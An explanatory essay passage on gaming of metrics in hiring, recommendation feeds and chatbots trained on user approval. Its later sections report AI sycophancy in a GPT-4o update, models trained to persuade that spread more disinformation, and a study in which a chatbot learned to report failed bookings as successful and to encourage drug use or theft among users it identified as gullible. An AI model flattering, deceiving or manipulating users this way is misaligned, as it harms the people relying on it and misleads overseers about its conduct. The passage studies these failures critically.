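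Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to show whether the cap slowed submissions. The total is also a poor test of a rule aimed at a few heavy users, since it can rise while their share of the moderators' time falls. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. It also restricts productive scientists and spammers alike, and prolific authors told Times Higher Education that their output had good explanations. Boboris calls the policy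 a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

### Other ways to screen

The most direct fix is a test that is hard to fake, such as a supervised piece of work or a live interview, but this takes time on both sides. For a job worth about $110 on Freelancer.com, where an employer seriously considers about 17 applicants, giving each an hour-long supervised test would cost more than the job. Past performance is quicker to check, but 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had not yet won a job on the platform, and an employer who relies on reputation gives them no way to start.

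An application fee could deter weak applicants, as the effort of writing once did. Suppose a job brings a worker a profit of $100, and an able worker wins one application in ten while a weak one wins one in a hundred. Any fee between $1 and $10 then keeps only the able worker in the market. Somebody receives the fee, whereas the hours spent on letters are lost. But the fee can't separate the two workers if employers can't tell them apart after they apply, because both then win equally often. A fee is also harder on people with little money, much as the price of coaching was.

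Secrecy appeals to institutions because applicants can't aim at a cutoff they don't know. Hardt and colleagues argue that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from who gets in. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate the rule from whatever examples they can find. Applicants who know someone on the inside don't have to guess, but the others can guess wrong, which can hurt the institution as well as them. If the institution secretly uses the cutoff of 80 and everyone believes it is 60, qualified applicants with scores between 60 and 80 see no need to fake a higher score. The institution then rejects them, losing half of all qualified applicants.

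A less familiar option is to publish the rule and make it partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies rules that give each applicant a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no. In the example, let that probability rise steadily from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at a score of 70. Each extra point then adds 0.05 to an applicant's chance and costs 0.05 to fake, so faking gains nothing, and with a slightly gentler slope it loses. Qualified applicants don't need to spend anything on faking, and the institution makes the wrong decision on 5% of applicants, compared with 20% at the cutoff of 60. The drawback is that luck decides the outcome for everyone who scores between 50 and 70, and a rejected applicant with 65 points will find that hard to accept. The slope also has to match the cost of faking. If software lowers that cost below 0.05 a point,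 applicants start faking again, and the institution has to flatten the slope and leave more of its decisions to chance.

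## Recommendation feeds, creators and viewers

Social media creators, like job applicants, respond to the rule used to rank them. A platform ranks posts for each viewer, mostly by how much it expects the viewer to click, like, comment and watch. Creators want to reach viewers because attention brings income or influence. Viewers want something worth their time and can leave if they don't get it. The platform earns advertising money while viewers stay, so it uses engagement as its proxy metric.

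Creators see which posts did well this week before they decide what to make next week, so the ranking rule affects which posts exist to be ranked. Showing people the most engaging posts would by definition produce the most engagement if the posts were fixed, but another rule might have led creators to make better ones.

### Quality and clickbait

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models content creation on a recommendation platform as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality to put into it, for example by checking facts, and how many gaming tricks to use, such as a sensational headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Viewers like quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends the post with the most engagement, excluding any that would make the viewer worse off than leaving the platform.

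Suppose two creators compete for one kind of viewer, and a recommendation is worth 9 to a creator. A unit of quality costs 1 and tricks cost nothing. Engagement is quality plus tricks, and the viewer's benefit is quality minus tricks, so nobody watches a post with more tricks than quality. A creator who puts 5 units of quality into a post will add 5 units of tricks, because they are free and raise the post's rank.

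No fixed choice of quality is stable. If one creator always made 5 units, the other would make slightly more and win every time. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random, with every level from 0 to 9 equally likely. A creator who picks 6 wins two times in three and earns 6 on average, which equals the cost of the post. Any other quality up to 9 also breaks even on average, so neither creator gains by changing. On average, the winning post has 6 units of quality and 6 units of tricks.

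Quality and tricks rise together in this equilibrium because viewers put up with more tricks when the quality is higher. They may still watch a carefully researched documentary with a lurid thumbnail, but the same thumbnail would drive them away from a dull documentary.

Now suppose a unit of tricks costs 0.5. Tricks are still the cheaper way to gain engagement, so creators still match each unit of quality with one of tricks, and the pair costs 1.5. Nobody will spend more than 9 to win 9, so quality stops at 6 and the winning post's quality averages only 4. Some of the money creators used to spend on quality now goes to tricks. Immorlica and colleagues proved that, with identical viewers, the average quality viewers see keeps falling as tricks become more expensive. They suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, because creators who don't know the rule waste effort working out how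 to game it.

This advice depends on tricks still taking less effort than quality. If a unit of tricks took more than 1 unit of effort in the example, creators would stop using them, and average quality would return to 6. A platform may therefore do harm by making clickbait slightly harder, even though making it very hard may do good.

For viewers, engagement ranking can be worse than no ranking at all. Suppose that tricks are free again and that even a post made without effort, such as a friend's holiday photo, is worth 9 to the viewer. The averages for the recommended post are then:

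| Ranking rule | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 6 | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| By quality | 6 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

When a feed ranks by engagement, creators add tricks until viewers would be just as happy to leave. Random ranking gives creators no reason to make any effort, but it also removes their incentive to annoy viewers.

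The platform does get more engagement this way, and Immorlica and colleagues proved that if viewers are all alike, it always gets at least as much as it would by ranking by quality. If viewers differ, it can get less. Suppose half of them leave at the first sign of a trick, and each unit of tricks lowers a post's value to the other half by 2. A creator can no longer please everyone with the same tricks. In equilibrium, each creator is equally likely to make an honest post, with a quality of up to 4.5, or one full of tricks, with a quality of up to 2.25. Neither invests much, because winning now usually brings only half the audience. A quarter of the time both choose tricks, and half the viewers find nothing they want to watch. Engagement averages about 3.7, compared with 6 if the platform ranked by quality.

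Even when viewers differ, engagement ranking can serve them better than random ranking, as Immorlica and colleagues found in some cases with two fairly similar kinds of viewer. Ranking by quality is an ideal, since platforms can't observe quality directly. The model also assumes that viewers know whether a post is worth watching before they watch it, but clickbait often works because they don't. If viewers can't tell beforehand, creators have less need to back up their tricks with quality.

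Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and tricks go together, using 1,730 sets of survey answers from Twitter users about posts in their feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of favourites. Angrier posts tended to have more favourites, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Non-political posts in the chronological feed showed almost no correlation. Favourites are also a form of engagement, which anger may attract directly, so angry posts could get more favourites even if they were no better than others.

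### When creators never settle

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies how creators choose what to post about, leaving aside the quality of their posts. Many recommenders describe each viewer and each post by a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The closer a post's arrow is to pointing the same way as a viewer's, the more the recommender predicts the viewer will like the post. In the paper's "exposure game", each creator picks a direction for their post's arrow and tries to get as large a share of viewers' attention as possible.

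Suppose three viewers have tastes that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and two creators each choose a direction for their posts. Each viewer sees the post closer to their taste. If one creator aims at 12, the other can aim at 6 and win the viewers at 4 and 8. Wherever one creator aims, the other can find a direction closer to two of the three viewers. The creators can't both win two viewers, so one of them always wants to move, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

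Suppose the engineers allow only positive numbers in the lists, a common technical choice, so that every viewer's arrow lies between 12 and 3 o'clock. Both creators then aim at the middle viewer, and neither gains by moving. Hron and colleagues proved that with two creators, two positive numbers per list and a system that shows only the closest post, a pure equilibrium always exists. With longer lists, there may be none. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but creators who each make one kind of post at a time may keep switching topics in response to one another.

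Exploration, the practice of showing some lower-ranked posts to learn who likes them, can also discourage niche content, even though it looks like a help to niche creators. Hron and colleagues proved that, in their model, enough exploration pushes all creators towards the same broadly appealing content, because a niche creator can no longer count on reaching the right audience. In simulations with real film ratings and music-listening data, creators made more similar content when exploration was high than when it was low. Creators in the model fully control where the system places their posts, which real creators can only approach by trial and error.

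A platform is unlikely to notice such effects in an ordinary A/B test, which shows a new ranking to some viewers and the old one to others. Creators make the same posts for both groups, and they take time to adapt. Hron and colleagues propose simulating creators' responses before a new ranking goes live.

### Viewers who train their feeds

Viewers can be strategic too. Suppose a viewer values a cat video at 1 but expects that watching it will make the feed show ten more cat videos in place of videos worth 0.3 more each. Watching it would gain the viewer 1 now and lose them 3 later, so they scroll past a video they would have enjoyed.

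*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the relationship between platform and viewer as a leader-follower game, in which the platform commits to a way of learning from behaviour and the viewer then chooses how to behave. A viewer who likes cat videos might skip one to avoid a feed full of them. If the viewer's and platform's interests are close enough, the skip helps the platform at first, because it steers the platform away from a feed the viewer doesn't want. But the data are valid only for the algorithm that produced them. If the platform later limits cat videos to one a day, the viewer would gladly watch that one, but the old data suggest a dislike of cats. Switching to a less obvious signal, such as how long viewers pause on a post, works only until viewers find out.

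Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for this behaviour in an experiment with a music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so the groups could differ only in what they believed about the algorithm. Participants who had read that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes. Those who had read that it gave more weight to listening time used them on 6.4, fewer than people given neither hint. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, so participants weren't simply doing what the experimenters seemed to want.

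Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also rated more songs and skipped more of them quickly. Nearly half of all participants said they behaved this way on real platforms, and some kept separate accounts for different moods or browsed in private mode. A five-minute session can't show how much this behaviour distorts a large platform's data.

Viewers' responses can also retrain a feed unintentionally. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%. Viewers liked the content shown in the campaign more than the recommender had predicted, so it served them more of that content, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

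### What a new ranking does to viewers

Most field studies compare rankings of existing posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

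Posts from the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. Readers liked the engagement feed very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18. For political posts at least, engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted to see.

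In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X (called Twitter until July 2023) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It had no effect on which party they said they supported.

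Turning the algorithm off changed little. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, users had begun to follow accounts that the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those accounts after it was off. This may help explain why earlier experiments that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one found no effect on political attitudes.

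*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. A browser extension changed participants' desktop feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election, and the final sample included 9,386 people. Some rankings moved up posts that were compassionate, curious or well reasoned, or that both parties might value. Another inserted news from reliable outlets.

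Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This would undo roughly two and a half years of growth in the US gap, which has been widening by about 0.6 points a year. The effect on the full index of polarisation was small, at 0.027 standard deviations, and only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

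Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking was therefore probably not maximising time spent, even with the existing posts. X may have optimised its feed for other forms of engagement, or optimised it poorly.

### What creators do in response

None of these experiments could show how creators would respond, because each changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, and creators post for everyone. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, but they couldn't measure it. The audit of Twitter may also understate the effect of engagement ranking, because if creators had already learned to write angrier posts, those posts were in the chronological feed too.

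Direct evidence from real platforms is mostly anecdotal. Hron and colleagues cite press reports about a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content. Political messages in Poland also reportedly became more negative. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of this the change caused.

Researchers can run controlled experiments if the creators are language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the 20 characters in the audience.

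For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and the characters voted. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the winner. In the other, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters had thought of both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. These are the results with text feedback, where the win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version:

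| Task and model | Win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
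| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The best-known figure from this work is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. More than 95% of Qwen's posts still passed the check, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Some of the headline results that the paper pairs also come from different training runs. For example, it reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback.

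Harm increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the errors were small. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. El and Zou checked 100 of the grader's decisions by hand and mostly agreed with them.

The audience is the weakest part of the experiment. Its members saw only the two messages, so they couldn't look up a product or catch a false death toll, and the model could lie without penalty. Real audiences can sometimes do both, and El and Zou note that this might reduce the harm. Each model also trained against its own messages rather than against rivals that were adapting at the same time. The experiment therefore shows that a creator's best response can become more deceptive when the audience can't check claims, but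 it doesn't show what equilibrium a market of such creators would reach.

### Other ways to rank

Matching posts to viewers' interests instead of predicting engagement can remove creators' incentive to make good posts. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows in a model that quality collapses if the platform recommends posts from a viewer's favourite category regardless of quality, because creators then have no reason to make an effort. A minimum quality standard restores the incentive. Some viewers then get posts that aren't good enough to be worth their attention, but that attention gives creators a reason to make better posts, which other viewers value more. The platform still has to measure quality to set the standard, and creators can game that measure as they gamed engagement.

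Platforms can also rank posts by what viewers say they want. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 posts they had for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of posts without such hostility greatly reduced it, without showing users more posts from their own side.

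Creators could adapt to this rule by flattering their audience's opinions, a problem that also affects chatbots trained on approval ratings. Viewers could also game it by asking for whatever they think will improve their feed. Because few people answer surveys, a small organised group could have a large influence.

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. It gives little boost to an angry attack that pleases only one side, so creators have a reason to write for both. Stray and colleagues tested versions of this idea, using software to assess the posts. The version that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value had no clear effect.

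Creators in that experiment didn't know about the new rankings, so they had no reason to game them. If a whole platform used the rankings, creators would know about them and have a reason to game them, for example by adding a few curious or compassionate phrases to an otherwise hostile post. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who rewrote their documents over 20 rounds to rank higher under a fixed language-model ranker. The features that helped a document rank well became less predictive of its independently judged quality. A bridging score from a language model would probably become less reliable in the same way.

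Votes from real people are harder to imitate, but people can pose as members of the other side when they vote. Suppose a post's score is the lower of its approval rates on the left and on the right, and each side has 100 voters. A post that pleases 90 voters on the left and 10 on the right scores 10%. If activists on the left open 100 accounts that pose as right-wing voters and approve the post, approval on the right rises to 110 out of 200, and the score to 55%. A platform can make this harder by inferring each voter's side from their past votes. The activists would then have to spend months voting for posts they hate, which would help their opponents.

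## Chatbots trained on approval and the competition for users

A developer can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, much as creators learn what to post from their viewers' reactions. This went wrong publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained within days that it flattered them absurdly. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

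AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

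### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the chatbot's memory and included fresher training data.

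Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 1.5 points. The candid answer still scores 0.5 points higher with either change alone, but 1 point lower with both.

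The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred it to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily. The only warnings came from some expert testers, who thought the model felt slightly off, and from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which objected to how eagerly it validated users and kept conversations going. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI followed the users' preference and later called this decision "the wrong call".

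In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. These are sensible changes, but the model that users got back, the March version of GPT-4o, was not candid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

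### When flattery is an equilibrium

A user wants good advice but can often judge an answer only by how it feels to read. Developers want users, and they use ratings and return visits as proxies for helpfulness. Training a chatbot on those measures will make it flatter users, even if the developer never intended that.

People do seem to reward flattery. In 2025, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who interacted with a flattering model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more willing to use it again. That was only a stated intention, but the test users at OpenAI did come back more often.

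Suppose 100 users choose between two equally capable chatbots, A and B. If both are candid or both flatter, the users split evenly. If only one flatters, it attracts 70 of them. Later, 10% of a flattering chatbot's users regret taking its advice. They move to the other chatbot if that one is candid, and otherwise give up on chatbots. The numbers of users each developer ends up with, A's first, are:

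| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **A is candid** | 50, 50 | 37, 63 |
| **A flatters** | 63, 37 | 45, 45 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each developer does better by flattering users, whatever the other does, so both flatter and end up with 45 users each instead of 50. The users are worse off too, since all of them now get flattery.

If 40% of users come to regret the advice, the result reverses and both developers choose candour. Against a candid rival, a chatbot ends up with 42 users if it flatters and 50 if it is candid. Against a flattering rival, it ends up with 30 users if it flatters and 58 if it is candid. At intermediate rates of regret, roughly 17% to 29%, one chatbot is candid and the other flatters.

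Reputation has some of the same effect before anyone gets hurt. If 10% have regrets but word gets around, and the flattering chatbot attracts fewer than 56 of the 100 users to begin with, candour is again the best response for both developers.

Reputation therefore discourages flattery only if users notice the harm, blame the chatbot for it and leave. An A/B test that ends before users have regrets measures only the gain. Users noticed the crude flattery of the April update within days, but the milder March version stayed in use for months. This suggests that reputation does more to limit how blatant flattery is than to prevent it.

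People who believe that a chatbot understands them as nobody else does are also unlikely to switch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that harm can appear late and affect users unevenly, though not how often the chatbot caused a crisis. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use chatbots more, but even so, heavy use is an unreliable sign that a chatbot is good for its users.

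In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, which fits the idea that a developer may lose users by making its chatbot less validating.

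In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he thought the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also begun letting customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This helps people who know they want candour, but the people most susceptible to flattery are the least likely to turn it off. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't describe the ChatGPT of late 2026.

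### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up, then collected new conversations with the updated version. The original model had safety training and almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

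In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of travelling. This could deceive anyone, because users can't see what the tool does. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for most people.

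They therefore also tested a mixed population in a therapy-like setting. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a gullible minority rewarded encouragement of habits such as drug use or theft. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their habits and behaved properly with everyone else.

Suppose an ordinary user gives sound advice 1 point and harmful encouragement 0, and a gullible user does the opposite. With two gullible users in 100, sound advice for everyone earns 98 points and harmful encouragement for everyone earns 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100 by giving each group what it prefers. Targeting gullible users this way adds only 2 points, but nothing in the reward penalises it. It is also hard to detect, because a tester who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance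 of seeing none with a gullible user.

The gullible characters' descriptions made their gullibility fairly plain. Gullibility is harder to detect in real users, though a chatbot with memory may have months of conversations to go on. The model in the experiment is tiny by 2026 standards, but Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the feedback, which doesn't improve as models do. They expected stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

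Two remedies helped less than the researchers had hoped. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. Using another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes left a subtler kind of manipulation. The filter is in effect another metric, and training reinforces whatever passes it and still pleases the user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers let the models write out private reasoning, it tended to justify whatever training had rewarded, so reading it would be an unreliable check.

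### Alignment through competition

In the table above, competition pushes developers towards flattery, but economists usually expect competition to help customers. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well even if no provider is aligned with her, meaning that no provider's interests exactly match hers. They model this as a leader-follower game with several leaders. Each provider first commits to a way of conversing, as a company does when it releases a fixed model, and the user then sees what is on offer and makes the best use of it.

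Their example is a doctor who consults medical chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each chatbot's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The doctor cares only about the patient, so neither chatbot is aligned with her. But the average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. The average is aligned with her because the extra 0.1 is the same for both drugs and doesn't affect which one is better.

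In general, write *u* for the user's payoff and *U*₁, …, *U*ₖ for the payoffs of *k* providers. Each depends on what the user does and on the facts of the case. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' payoffs, and ε measures how far outside it the user's payoff lies, after allowing for the constant.

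Collina and colleagues proved that if the user tries out the providers and then deals only with the one that serves her best, then in every Nash equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. The proof is short when ε is zero. Suppose the doctor did worse than this in some equilibrium. Either chatbot could then switch to the answers an aligned one would give, and she would choose it. Neither gains by switching in equilibrium, so each one's payoff is at least as high as it would be if she got aligned answers, and so is the average of their payoffs. But that average equals the doctor's payoff plus a constant, so her payoff must also be at least as high, which contradicts the assumption that she did worse.

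The same bound holds for a user who consults all the providers, if one aligned provider could tell her exactly what to do. Collina and colleagues also give a version with larger error terms for users who choose less precisely.

They also tested whether a mix of models can represent people better than any single model. They gave one language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and compared its ratings with the average ratings of real viewers. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had a squared error 71% lower than the best single version. In simulated markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider usually benefited the user significantly.

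### A bias that every provider shares

The drug companies' biases cancel because they are in different directions. Collina and colleagues give a second reason to expect their condition to hold: developers may all try to serve the user's interests but make random errors. If those errors are independent and average out to zero, enough models will together come close to the user's interests. Their formula guarantees this only with many models. For a decision with four possible actions and five possible states of the facts, 335 models are enough to bring the plain average within 0.1 of the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

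A bias towards engagement is different, because every provider that earns money from usage shares it. Suppose each provider's payoff is the user's own payoff plus 0.3 whenever she stays for another hour. Any weighted average of these payoffs contains the same 0.3. The best constant adjustment is 0.15, halfway between 0 and 0.3, which leaves ε at 0.15. The theorem then guarantees only that the user loses no more than 0.3, the full size of the bias, however many providers there are.

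Suppose another hour with the chatbot raises a user's payoff by 0.3 on half of all evenings and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, and she can't tell which kind of evening it is. A chatbot that told her to stop on a bad evening would raise her payoff by 0.2, but the provider would give up the 0.3 it gets when she stays, a net fall of 0.1 in its own payoff. So no provider tells her. She stays every evening, because on average that is still slightly better than never staying, and she ends up 0.1 an evening worse off than with an aligned provider. Adding more providers with the same business model would not change this.

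A single provider without the bias would be enough, because the user could choose it. A provider with the opposite bias would also be enough, such as a company that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing behind every extra hour of use. The outcome therefore depends on how differently the providers make their money, which the number of providers doesn't show.

The film ratings are weak evidence that models share biases in practice. The plain average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. Weighting the versions unequally recovered much of the loss, but finding those weights required knowing the viewers' true ratings.

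The theorem is also hard to apply to flattery because it assumes that the user can work out how well each provider would serve her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user is unrealistically skilled. Participants in Cheng's experiments trusted the flattering model more. If users choose a chatbot on that basis, an honest provider can enter the market and fail to win them over. Competition then rewards whatever users mistake for good service, which is how the developers in the payoff table ended up flattering.

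### Better models, worse service

When providers compete for users, better technology can leave those users worse off, even if they judge the providers perfectly. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*. In their model, providers try to win as many users as possible, and each user picks a provider that gives the right answer for them, or picks one at random if none does.

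Suppose there are three providers and 100 users, 60 of whom need the answer "yes" and 40 "no". At first the providers can't tell users apart, so each has to give everyone the same answer. A single provider would say "yes" and be wrong for 40 people. With three providers, two say "yes" and get 30 users each, while the third says "no" and gets 40. No provider gains by switching its answer, and every user finds a provider that is right for them.

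Now better data let the providers distinguish two groups of 50.

| Group | Need "yes" | Need "no" | What the three providers answer | Users with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | One "yes", two "no" | 0 |
| Second | 40 | 10 | Three "yes" | 10 |

The best single provider is now wrong for 30 people instead of 40, so the technology has improved. But when all three providers say "yes" to the second group, each gets a third of its 50 users, about 17, and one that switched to "no" would get only 10. All three therefore say "yes", and ten users who used to get the right answer no longer get it from any provider.

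In general, if a share α of a group needs the less common answer and there are *m* providers, some provider will offer that answer if α is above 1/*m* and none will if it is below. In the second group α is a fifth, so there would have to be at least six providers before any found it worthwhile to serve the ten users. Perfect predictions would also ensure that nobody is left out. The harm comes at intermediate stages, when a minority has become too small to be worth serving but the models still can't identify its members.

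Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with image classifiers, where users sometimes got more errors when competing providers used features from a better network. These providers become alike because better data make the same answer the best response for each of them, whereas the employers discussed earlier became alike because a vendor sold them the same hiring model.

Many companies that offer AI services don't build the models at all. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study a market with three layers, in which developers supply models, platforms each choose one, and users choose a platform. A platform earns more the more users it attracts and the better it serves them. In one of their examples there are two platforms and two equally large types of user, for whom the available models have these scores:

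| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A users** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| **Type B users** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If only the first two models exist, one platform uses model 1 and serves type A users, while the other uses model 2 and serves type B. The average user gets 0.85. When model 3 arrives, the first platform adopts it because it is slightly better for type A. The second platform can keep model 2 and the type B users, which earns it half of 0.80, or 0.40. If it switches to model 3, the two platforms share all the users equally, and it earns half of that model's average score of 0.84, or 0.42. It therefore switches, and the average user gets 0.84, slightly less than before, even though model 3 is better on average than either of the old models. If the second platform had kept model 2, the average would have been 0.855.

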